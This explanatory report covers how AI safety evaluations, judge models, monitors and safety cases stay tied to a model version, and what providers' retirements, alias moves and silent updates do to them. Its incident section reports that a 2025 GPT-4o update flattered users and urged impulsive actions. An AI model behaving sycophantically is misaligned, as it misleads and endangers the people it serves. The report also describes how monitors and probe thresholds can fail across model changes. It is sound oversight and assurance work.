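# Keeping AI safety assurances valid when the underlying model is retired or changed

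## How safety evidence is tied to a model version

Many AI products run on a model that belongs to another company. A *provider*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, runs a large language model and sells access to it. A *deployer* builds a product on that model, such as a medical chatbot, and is responsible for the product's safety. Before release, the deployer gathers evidence that the product behaves acceptably. It runs tests, sets up monitoring, and may write an argument that the product as a whole is safe enough. It does all of this with one version of the model. The provider decides how long that version stays available, and can withdraw or change it while the product is still in use.

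A test result describes the system tested, and a successor may behave differently. Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem. A program also depends on other people's code, but its developer can pick a numbered version of a library, test it, and upgrade when ready. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, argue that hosted language models take away this control, because a provider can change the system behind an internet address without changing the address.

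A hypothetical insurer runs a claims assistant on a hosted model, which it requests by a dated version name and has fine-tuned on its past claim letters. Its safety team wrote 1,000 test prompts, including requests to approve a fraudulent claim or reveal another customer's medical details, and a second language model grades the answers. The assistant can order payments, but the insurer's server rejects any single payment above €2,000. Of these safeguards, only the payment limit works the same way with any model.

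### What a deployed system consists of

The core of an AI system is its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds to a given text. Serving software loads the weights onto machines, routes each request to one of them, and picks the words of the answer one at a time. The provider may also add its own instructions, in a *system prompt* that the model reads before the user's message, and filters that block certain requests or answers. Anthropic calls its filters safety classifiers and describes them as smaller automated AI systems that detect dangerous requests and harmful outputs.

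The deployer adds a system prompt for its own product and connects *tools*, which are functions the model can call, such as the insurer's payment system. It may also commission a *fine-tune*, which is a base model trained further on the deployer's own data. Who controls these parts depends on where the model runs.

| Part | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | Deployer |
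| Serving software | Provider | Deployer |
| Provider's system prompt and filters | Provider | Absent, unless the deployer adds its own |
| Fine-tune | Deployer supplies the data; provider stores and runs the result | Deployer |
| Deployer's system prompt and tools | Deployer | Deployer |
| Checks on the deployer's own server | Deployer | Deployer |

A provider's promise of stability usually covers only some of the components the provider controls. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a model ID stay the same for as long as the ID exists, but the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the part that picks the words) can all change. Anthropic adds that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, and that they are the most likely explanation when a customer notices odd behaviour from a previously stable model.

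A safety test result can go out of date when a developer changes its filters, even if the model's weights stay the same. Anthropic, for example, runs its classifiers on every user request to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and has kept revising its safeguards since it launched Fable 5. A prompt that a filter blocked during a test might get through a month later, or the reverse.

A deployer can also opt in to having a different model answer requests that the classifiers block, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes. The response names the model that produced it, and for about an hour, later messages in the same conversation may go straight to the substitute. The deployer can list up to three substitutes or let Anthropic choose, in which case it may be serving answers from a model it has never tested. An evaluation with this option switched on measures a mixture of models, so the evaluator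 needs to know which one produced each answer. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, logs this, as the institute's *Fallbacks* explains.

The same gap between model and system affects the safety scores that providers publish. To check the underlying model's behaviour, OpenAI ran the disallowed-content tests in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) without its system-level safeguards. That is a sensible thing to measure, but a deployer who cites the scores is citing evidence about a configuration its customers will not use. Test results also depend on the software that runs the test. In The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI observes that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, while the model checkpoint, configuration, test harness and grading are all still changing.

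### Names, snapshots and aliases

A *snapshot* is a fixed, usually dated, version of a model that a deployer can request by name. An *alias* is a model name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) give `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` as an example of a snapshot and `gpt-4o` as an example of an alias. Their paper, *LLM Code Smells*, catalogues nine poor practices in code that calls language models, including requesting a model by its alias. They warn that the weights, prompts and safety filters behind an alias can change without notice, and that nobody can later match a logged answer to a particular build of the model.

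A model's name does not always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for a dated snapshot, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its model names between the two. Google labels some of its aliases more plainly, as in `gemini-flash-latest`, and changes the model behind such a name at every new release, whether stable, preview or experimental. Google writes that its stable models "usually don't change", which leaves open the possibility that they sometimes do. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced the alias `gpt-5.6`, which according to OpenAI's *Changelog* routes requests to `gpt-5.6-sol`. A month later the name GPT-5.6 Sol covered two models, because OpenAI put an updated version into ChatGPT while its coding product Codex stayed on the earlier one. OpenAI's safety report distinguishes them by month of release.

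### The kinds of change

Four things can happen to the system that the deployer tested.

The provider can retire the snapshot. *Deprecation* is the announcement that a model will be retired, *retirement* is the date from which requests to it fail, and the *notice period* is the time between them, which varies by provider and type of model. Some providers, including OpenAI, call retirement "shutdown". On Google's cloud platform, a request to a retired model typically returns a 404 ("not found") error, which is inconvenient but hard to miss.

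Some deployers will not see any error when their model is replaced. On Azure, Microsoft lets customers choose an upgrade policy for each OpenAI model they deploy. If automatic upgrades are off, the product stops working on the model's retirement date. A second setting moves the product to the next available version on that date, and a third moves it as soon as a new default version comes out. The insurer could therefore request a dated version and believe it had fixed the model, but a setting somebody chose at installation could still switch the product to a different one. The product would keep running, but none of the insurer's test results would apply to the new model.

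A provider can point a model alias to a new snapshot. The provider may well announce the change, but the deployer's code stays the same, so the deployer's organisation can easily overlook it. OpenAI's *API Overview* tells developers to expect differences in behaviour between snapshots, and recommends that they pin a version and run their own evaluations.

A *silent update* is a change in what a model name serves that the provider did not announce to deployers beforehand. It may affect the weights, or only the serving software or the filters. The deployer sees little except that the answers have changed. Chishti and colleagues list the possible causes as new weights, altered safety policies, changes in the serving system and ordinary randomness, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently. They note that a deployer can hardly tell these causes apart without information from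 the provider. Pinning a snapshot protects against alias moves and, if the provider keeps its word, against silent changes to the weights, but not against changes to the filters.

The last kind of change is one the deployer makes itself. The insurer might rewrite its system prompt, connect a new tool, retrain the fine-tune, raise the payment limit, or adopt a newer snapshot before it has to. It knows what changed and when, and it can test the change before it reaches customers. These are large advantages, but they depend on somebody treating even a two-line prompt edit as a change to the tested system.

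### Weights that the deployer holds

Some developers publish their models' weights for download. A deployer can keep a copy indefinitely, confirm that the file has not changed, and run it ten years later if it still has suitable hardware. No provider can retire or update that copy. This gives the firmest basis for long-lived evidence, which may be reason enough for some deployers to accept a weaker model. But the deployer must also do what the provider used to do, including supplying filters, and weaknesses discovered after the download remain in the weights until someone trains them out.

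Fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour either. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that a model can run in a degraded state. The operator may have stored the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory (quantisation), or the serving software may contain bugs or put messages in a format the model was not trained on. The Network considers this a particular risk for evaluators who host models themselves, and suggests comparing a small trial run with published scores to catch it. It also notes that the same weights can have materially different capabilities when served by different companies. A deployer that rents a published model from a hosting company is therefore in the same position as users of other hosted models, except that it can take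 the weights elsewhere.

### The assurances that depend on a version

A *safety evaluation* is a set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. The insurer can reuse its 1,000 prompts after a model is retired, but the score applies only to the combination of weights, filters, system prompt and settings that was tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep complete logs and to record the model version, the provider, the exact revision of the test code, the prompt templates, the settings and whether safeguards were on. It also recommends several trials per prompt, since answers vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Two models with the same total score may fail different prompts. If the old and new models each pass 970 of the insurer's prompts, the new one may still fail some that the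 old one passed. Each of these is called a *negative flip*.

A *judge* is a language model that grades the outputs of another model. The insurer's score therefore depends on two model versions, and the judge has its own retirement date. If the judge changes, identical answers can receive different grades, so a drop in the score may have nothing to do with the assistant. Under the same guidance, evaluators should hold the grader and the scoring criteria constant in any comparison, and check a judge against human gradings on a representative sample. That check applies only to the version of the judge that was tested, not to later ones. Providers face the same problem. OpenAI cautions that scores across its successive safety reports are generally not directly comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

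A fine-tuned model is tied to one base model because fine-tuning adjusts that model's weights, and the adjustments are meaningless without the original weights. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model on the same schedule as its base. The insurer keeps its claim letters and can use them to fine-tune a successor if the provider offers that, but the result is a new model with no test history.

A *monitor* watches a system in use and flags unsafe inputs or behaviour. Some monitors read only text and depend only loosely on the model version, but the deployer tuned them on one model's phrasing, and another model may phrase the same misbehaviour differently. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical state while it works. That state differs from model to model, sometimes even in the number of values it contains, so a probe built for one model may not run on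 another. Providers seldom expose this state to customers, so probes are mostly an option for providers and for deployers that host their own weights. Two measures describe how well such a classifier works. *AUROC* is the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The *operating point* is the pair of false-positive and true-positive rates at the threshold in use. Somebody chose that threshold from one model's scores, so it can be wrong for a new model even if the AUROC does not fall.

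A *safety case* uses all this evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Because each piece of evidence is tied to a model version, the safety case is too. When the model changes, the deployer first needs a *change impact analysis* to identify which claims and evidence the change might invalidate. The deployer then needs *revalidation*, a new test of whether existing evidence or an existing control still holds. *Re-certification* is the renewed decision, by the deployer or an outside body, that the changed system may be used.

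Suppose the insurer's safety case claims that the assistant will not cause large financial losses, and supports this claim with the payment limit and the evaluation. After a change of model, the server will still reject a payment of €5,000 because it exceeds the limit. But how often the assistant orders a wrong payment below the limit, such as €1,900, depends on the model, and the insurer has evidence about this only for the old model.

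## Retirement dates, notice periods and how applications respond

The insurer's test results stop being useful when its model is retired, so it needs to know the retirement date in advance. The four large sellers of hosted models follow different retirement rules.

OpenAI's notice periods depend on the class of model. It gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, which are meant for production use, and at least three months for image models and specialised variants, such as versions tuned for chat or coding. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and OpenAI may retire any model faster if safety or compliance requires it. These classes can change while a deployer is using a model. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* did not yet place image models in the three-month class. In November, OpenAI gave three months' notice for `gpt-image-2`, which it will retire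 less than ten months after the model's snapshot date.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also lists a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model, such as 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2. In the first half of 2025, the company gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, but every notice since December 2025 has been between 60 and 62 days.

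Google publishes the earliest possible shutdown date for a stable model and sets the exact date later, according to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of how developers react to retirements. Preview models get at least two weeks' notice. On Google's cloud platform, the terms of service set the minimum notice period, according to Google's *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations*. Notice can be short in practice. On 15 June 2026, Google announced that its Imagen 4 image models would shut down on 17 August, nine weeks later, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that reproduces Google's changelog.

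Microsoft sets a model's retirement date when it launches the model on its cloud, normally 18 months ahead, and grants no extensions. It reminds customers at least 60 days before retirement. But it names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before, saying that an earlier choice might no longer be the best one available, so deployers may have only about 90 days to test the replacement. In June 2026, Microsoft listed GPT-5 for 18 months but the newer GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 for 12.

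### One model, several retirement dates

The same snapshot can retire on different dates depending on where a deployer buys it. OpenAI sells its models through its own API, and Microsoft sells them too.

| Snapshot | OpenAI's API | Microsoft's cloud, June 2026 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2026 |
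| `o3-2025-04-16` | 11 December 2026 | 16 October 2026 |
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | 11 December 2026 | 6 February 2027 |

Neither platform is consistently slower. Finished products also have their own retirement dates. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4.1 would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, with no change to the API. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users of its coding assistant Copilot less than four weeks' notice before the model was removed there on 1 June. Anyone who reads that GPT-4.1 has been retired still needs to check the platform they use.

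Knowing which platform hosts a model may not be enough to determine when it will be retired. Anthropic writes that its dates apply on Microsoft's Foundry service, but Microsoft's June schedule listed Claude Opus 4.1 as leaving Foundry on 19 October 2026, ten weeks after Anthropic's date. And on 31 March 2026 Microsoft moved customers with "Standard" deployments, which process data in a single region, from two older versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, although its June schedule still listed an October retirement for those versions. Microsoft did not offer GPT-5.1 as a Standard deployment until the switch, so these customers could test it beforehand only on another type of deployment.

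The time from a model's release to its retirement varies widely. The table below measures this time from the date in the snapshot's name, which may be a few days before the public release. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it uses Google's release date.

| Model | Start | Retirement | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 preview | 27 February 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 4.5 months | 91 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months | 62 days |
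| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 months | Not published |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 183 days |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | 92 days |

Kim cites industry trackers that put current model lifetimes at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. The table suggests this is too low for general-purpose models, which have recently lasted 13 to 16 months. But deployers seldom start using a model on the day it is released. If the insurer had spent four months testing Claude Opus 4 before launching its assistant, that testing would have supported nine months of use, the last two after the retirement notice.

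Providers also change dates they have already announced. Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* originally listed 5 February 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google later postponed it to 31 March and then to 1 June. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought the end of new fine-tuning jobs forward from 6 January 2027 to 15 December 2026.

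### Why GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three months

On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" version of each on 14 January 2027. That gave users 92 days' notice, about half the stated minimum for generally available models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out the shortfall and found no reason for it in OpenAI's entry. By the end of October a developer had complained on the OpenAI Developer Forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

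None of the published exceptions seems to fit. The four models are not previews, and they do not resemble the chat, coding and research variants that OpenAI gives as examples of its three-month class. The safety and compliance exception would permit short notice, but OpenAI did not invoke it. The company had not shortened all its notices either. Two weeks earlier it had given six months for GPT-5.1 and for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it lists as an example of a model that requires only three months' notice. On that same day it gave 97 days for `tts-1` and two other text-to-speech models.

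The reason is therefore not public. OpenAI had kept to six months' notice for its general-purpose models in April and June 2026, so the October notice may be an exception. A deployer with a safety case to maintain should still plan for three months' notice.

### How the news reaches a deployer

OpenAI and Anthropic announce model retirements in their documentation and email customers who are using the model. Anthropic tells customers on cloud platforms not to rely on an email. Kim adds that the email goes to whoever created the account, who may be a contractor who left long ago. Kim also found several developers who learned of a retirement from the error it caused.

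Retirement announcements can contain mistakes. OpenAI's April 2026 email covered about thirty models, and developers pointed out problems in it in a forum thread, *Deprecation notice*. The email listed the alias `gpt-4-turbo` but not the snapshot behind it, so readers had to guess whether the snapshot would be retired too. It also gave an October shutdown date for a model that OpenAI had already shut off in March. A speech model later disappeared from OpenAI's list and then reappeared.

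A program can check the dates more reliably than a person reading email. OpenAI now includes a shutdown date in a model's API entry. Microsoft has a similar service, but it uses the word "Deprecated" inconsistently. In its documentation, the word describes a model that still works for existing customers, while in the data its API returns, it describes a model that is no longer available, and the warning stage is called "Deprecating". If the insurer's script waits for "Deprecated", it will send its alert after the assistant has stopped working. Kim recommends a check that compares every model name in the code with the provider's retirement list and blocks new software releases as the retirement date approaches.

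### Keeping access after the date

In some cases, OpenAI may keep a retired model running for a customer that buys dedicated capacity, meaning machines reserved for that customer. It publishes no price or conditions and refers customers to its sales team. This option would preserve the insurer's evidence almost intact, but the insurer cannot count on it without a signed contract.

Another platform may keep the model for longer, which matters most for fine-tunes. OpenAI will stop running fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, whereas Microsoft plans to run those trained on its cloud until 14 October 2027. Only deployers who trained their fine-tunes on Microsoft's cloud benefit from the extra nine months.

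Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Preserved weights could one day let investigators re-examine an old model's behaviour, but they don't help a running product because customers cannot send requests to them. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement also cuts researchers off from models they need for comparative studies.

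A deployer has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Once the old model is shut down, the insurer cannot test it on new prompts and can compare the successor only with the answers the insurer saved. In October 2026, a user of the OpenAI forum was looking for archived outputs of a GPT-3.5 version that had been shut down two years earlier. The insurer should run its 1,000 prompts several times on the old model and store the full answers before the shutdown.

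### Evaluation tools that retire

A deployer can also lose the tools it used to test a model. OpenAI's Evals product stored customers' test sets and graded the answers. OpenAI announced its closure on 3 June 2026, made existing evaluations read-only on 31 October and set the final shutdown for 30 November. A deployer on GPT-4o that kept its tests there therefore had 17 days after the notice of 14 October to edit them.

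OpenAI recommends moving to Promptfoo, an open-source testing program whose maker OpenAI agreed to acquire in March 2026. The deployer must recreate its test data, prompts, model settings and scoring criteria there. According to the forum thread *Deprecation notice* on Evals, one customer followed the migration guide but could not find the export button it described. Moving can also change the scores, since they depend partly on the test software. The insurer would do well to run the old model in both tools while both are still available. Otherwise it may change the model and the testing tool at the same time and be unable to tell which change affected the score.

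Safety filters have retirement dates too. In October 2025 OpenAI withdrew its `text-moderation` models, which classify text as harmful or harmless, after six months' notice. Deployers who screened messages with them had to switch to the successor and repeat their tests of what gets blocked.

### What software research found about deprecation

Starting in the 1970s, the computer scientist Meir Lehman formulated laws of software evolution. The first is that a program used in the real world must keep adapting or become steadily less satisfactory, because the world around it changes. A later one is that its quality will appear to decline unless somebody maintains it rigorously. By this account, the insurer's assistant would need maintenance even if no provider ever retired a model.

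Programmers are nevertheless slow to adapt. When developers want to remove a function from a software library, they usually mark it as deprecated, so that programmers who use it see a warning. The function normally keeps working for at least one more release. Kim summarises two studies of how programmers respond. Robbes and colleagues (2012) tracked deprecated functions through a large collection of Smalltalk programs and found that many of the programs that used them were never changed in response. Sawant and colleagues (2018) found that Java developers largely ignore the warnings and never update most of their uses of deprecated functions.

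Developers can't keep using the old version of a hosted model after it is retired. Ignoring a software library's deprecation warning, by contrast, is often sensible, because the old version keeps working, although it will miss later security fixes.

A second difficulty is that the assistant can run on the replacement model but behave differently. In software, a behavioural breaking change occurs when a function keeps its name and inputs but does something different, so the program still runs but produces wrong results. Jayasuriya and colleagues (2024) showed that such changes in a library affect the applications built on it. These changes are usually accidental in ordinary software, whereas a successor model still accepts and returns text but gives different answers in many places by design. The insurer can get the assistant running again by editing one name, but that doesn't show whether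 the assistant is still safe.

### How developers responded to retirements

Kim measured what developers do when a provider retires a model they use, using data from GitHub, a website where programmers store code. Each saved change, or commit, has a date and a short message. Kim searched for messages that combined the name of a retired model or service with words such as "migrate" or "deprecated", and collected 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects between 2024 and September 2026.

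Kim then matched the commits to 46 official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, discarding commits by automated update programs and those that moved an application *to* the retired model from an older one. This left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models or services that had already been shut down.

Keyword searches produce errors, so two graduate researchers independently read a sample of 300 commits, drawn equally from the three providers and from before and after each shutdown. They agreed closely on most questions. Only 62% of the commits were genuine migrations. The others included updates to model lists and commits that only mentioned a model's name. False matches were more common before shutdown, and Kim adjusted the results for this.

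After the adjustment, an estimated 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date (95% confidence interval 79 to 84%), compared with 72% before it. The typical migration came 39 days after shutdown, and only 9% of the late ones came within a week. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. The 85 projects that went through two or more retirements were late just as often the second time, though they reacted faster once they were late. Abstraction layers, which let an application switch between models through one common interface, made the edit smaller but didn't make migrations more punctual.

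A late migration does not always mean that the product had broken. Of the genuine late migrations that the two researchers read, 40% were repairs to a working product, 45% were planned changes whose messages mentioned no failure, and 14% were tidying up. Some developers had presumably stopped using the model in time and cleaned up the code later. On these figures, roughly a third of all migrations were emergency repairs.

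Applications tended to migrate earlier when they had longer notice. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, and 89% of migrations were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI. OpenAI gave a full year's notice before closing its Assistants API, a service for building chatbots, and 13% of those migrations were late. Kim estimates that multiplying the notice period by about 2.7 cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly three quarters.

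That estimate probably depends heavily on the Assistants API. When Kim's unadjusted figures for the other retirements are pooled, 86% of migrations were late after 60 to 76 days' notice, and 78% were late after 179 to 234 days. For `gpt-4-vision-preview`, an OpenAI model with six months' notice, 97% were late. Kim also points out that leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, not just changing a name, which may have encouraged people to plan. So a year's notice seems to help a great deal, but the evidence that six months works much better than two is weak.

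The firmness of a retirement date may also affect when developers update their applications. In the week after each of three Anthropic shutdowns, developers made 25 times as many fixes as in a normal week beforehand. When Google postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.0 Flash, developers kept moving off the model at an almost constant rate, with no rush before or after the final date.

The most worrying cases for safety are silent failures, which nobody noticed. The researchers found 14 among 180 genuine migrations, or 8%. In these applications, error-handling code caught the message that the model was gone and returned something else, such as an apology or an empty result. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. If the insurer's assistant had a fraud check that treated an empty answer as "no fraud found", a retirement would disable the check while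 payments continued. Kim advises developers to make such errors obvious.

Few developers appear to have tested the new model. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite (a fixed set of tests that a developer repeats after each change). About 11% of the commits added a line of code that looked like a test. Kim concludes that most of the switches went unmeasured. That may be slightly too harsh, since a team can run its tests elsewhere without mentioning them in a commit. But even if the true share were several times higher, most applications would still have changed models without a documented check.

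The study covers only public code. It misses developers who migrated without naming the old model and those who abandoned their application, and GitHub's search limits cut off results for the busiest months. A regulated insurer with a formal release process may well do better than these projects, but nobody has published comparable figures for private companies.

### The insurer's calendar

Suppose the insurer does its revalidation tasks one after another. The durations below, in calendar days, are assumptions for a small team with other duties.

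| Task | Days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Read the notice and name a responsible person | 5 | 5 |
| Change impact analysis | 7 | 12 |
| Record the old model's answers to the 1,000 prompts | 5 | 17 |
| Check the judge against human gradings | 8 | 25 |
| Choose a successor and adapt the system prompt | 12 | 37 |
| Retrain the fine-tune, if the provider still allows it | 14 | 51 |
| Run the 1,000 prompts and review negative flips | 10 | 61 |
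| Fix failures and test again | 14 | 75 |
| Reset the monitors' thresholds | 10 | 85 |
| Update the safety case and decide on re-certification | 14 | 99 |
| Move customers over in stages | 14 | 113 |

With 60 days' notice, the old model is retired one day before the first round of tests is complete. By then the insurer knows of some failures but has fixed none. It can either switch off the assistant and process claims by hand, or run a model that nobody has approved. With six months' notice (about 183 days), the insurer finishes with 70 days to spare. The 92 days that OpenAI gave for GPT-4o would include Christmas and end while the team was still updating the safety case.

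The first four tasks do not require the successor, so the insurer can do most of that work before any notice arrives. The remaining seven take 88 days, which just fits the roughly 90 days that Microsoft makes a replacement available for testing but is still four weeks longer than Anthropic's 60 days.

A deployer can gain those weeks by starting when a plausible successor comes out rather than when the old model's retirement is announced. Anthropic announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, and recommended Claude Opus 5.5 as the replacement. Anthropic's earliest retirement dates appear to fall one year after release, which would mean that Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026, 122 days before Opus 4.5's retirement date. A deployer who began the 113 days of work then would finish with nine days left.

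## Detecting changes the provider has not announced

A retirement has a date and usually causes an error eventually, but a deployer can detect a silent update only from the model's answers. In the cases providers have documented, user complaints usually exposed the problem, and the provider took between a few days and several weeks to fix it.

### Documented incidents

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised safety concerns about mental health and risky behaviour. The company had combined several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes probably weakened the main reward signal,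 which had limited sycophancy.

User feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the sycophancy problem clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good before the launch. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it proactively. Since the update went to ChatGPT, a deployer that requested a dated snapshot through the API should not have received it.

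Pinning a snapshot did not protect users from three bugs in Anthropic's serving software in August and September 2025. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the first began on 5 August, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers increased that share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. A user who had reached a wrong server once was likely to be sent there again, so some users were affected much more often than these averages suggest.

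The other two bugs date from 25 August. One was a misconfiguration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other arose when new code for choosing words triggered a hidden compiler fault that could exclude the most probable word. Anthropic confirmed that this fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted the company's incident notice on his blog on 9 September, five weeks after the first bug appeared. The last fix reached Amazon's cloud on 18 September. Anthropic reported no effect on safety behaviour, but this is weak reassurance because its usual checks, which include safety evaluations, had missed the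 loss of quality that users reported.

The insurer would probably have missed the first bug too. If it had run its 1,000 test prompts once on 6 August, about eight would have reached the wrong servers. Eight slightly worse answers would have changed the total score no more than chance does.

In May 2025, some developers who requested one dated version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received another. Google disclosed the redirection in its release announcement for a new preview, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`, stating that the previous one, 03-25, "now points to the most recent version", as 9to5Google reported. A developer who posted in the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* had found the newer name in the response to a request for the older one.

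The redirection did not apply everywhere. A free experimental version of the March model still answered under its own name on 7 May, according to the thread *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025). In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, a user wrote that Google's Vertex cloud service was also an exception.

The Gemini change may have affected safety behaviour. The developer of an app for trauma survivors complained that the app could no longer handle sensitive content, and asked Google to restore settings that had let users consent to such content. Another user in his thread, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, blamed the redirection. Techzine reported that Google knew of the complaint but had given no explanation, so the cause remains uncertain.

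Three changes to Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code led to about six weeks of complaints, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). On 4 March 2026, Anthropic reduced how much the model reasons by default before answering, and told users in the product. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short.

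In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic credits users who sent in specific, reproducible examples. The company had tested the new instruction for several weeks without finding a regression, but when it then ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic had undone all three changes by 20 April. It reported no safety effect, and customers who called the models through the API were unaffected.

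Unannounced changes to a system prompt can do more harm than that. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, received a version with an altered system prompt. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of code answers that ran without editing had fallen from 52% to 10%. Chauvin and colleagues point out that these were explicitly different versions, although the study is often cited as evidence of silent updates. Chishti and colleagues, for example, describe the drop as happening "without any version change". Part of the drop occurred because the later version tended to wrap its code in markup, which makes even a correct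 program fail a test that runs the raw answer. A deployer whose software also ran the raw answers would still have had a broken product.

### Why identical requests get different answers

A deployer can only recognise a change if it knows how much the answers vary without one. A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The *temperature* T controls how random the draw is:

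P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

That should make answers repeatable, but the scores still fluctuate. A provider processes many customers' requests in batches, and batch size can affect how the hardware rounds its calculations. Successive requests may also run on different chips. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities of the possible replies fluctuated around an average. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny fluctuation can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts at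 this setting to two published models, running each model both through hosting services and on their own machines. The hosted and local answers never matched exactly.

Version 2026-10-21 of Anthropic's API returns an error if a request sets `temperature` or the related settings `top_p` and `top_k`, which restrict sampling to the more probable tokens. Earlier versions already reject non-default values of these settings for Claude 4.7 and later models. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through prompts instead, but a prompt cannot make random sampling repeatable.

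Without this control, a deployer needs more samples. Suppose the insurer's assistant refuses a certain fraudulent request 98% of the time, and an update lowers this to 90%. The insurer needs about 140 answers from before the update and 140 from after it, by a standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

The removal also makes old and new results harder to compare. If the insurer tested Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, it cannot repeat the test at that setting on Claude Opus 5.5, so any difference in the score could come from the model or the setting. The insurer can avoid this by rerunning the tests on Opus 4.5 at the default settings before that model retires in January 2027.

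### Canary prompts

The simplest check is to log the model name returned with each answer and compare it with the name requested. This is free and was enough to reveal the Gemini redirection. But it only catches changes that the provider's software reports, so it would have missed the Anthropic bugs, which did not involve a different model.

*Canary prompts* are a small, fixed set of prompts that a deployer sends on a schedule to see whether the answers have changed. The insurer could set them up as follows:

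1. Choose about 20 prompts close to the limits of acceptable behaviour, such as a claim that the assistant flags as suspicious only some of the time. A prompt that always gets the same response may not react to a small change.
2. Send each prompt many times over several days and record how much the results vary.
3. Repeat a smaller number of runs every day with the same system prompt and settings.
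4. Grade the answers by fixed rules where possible, because a judge may change too.
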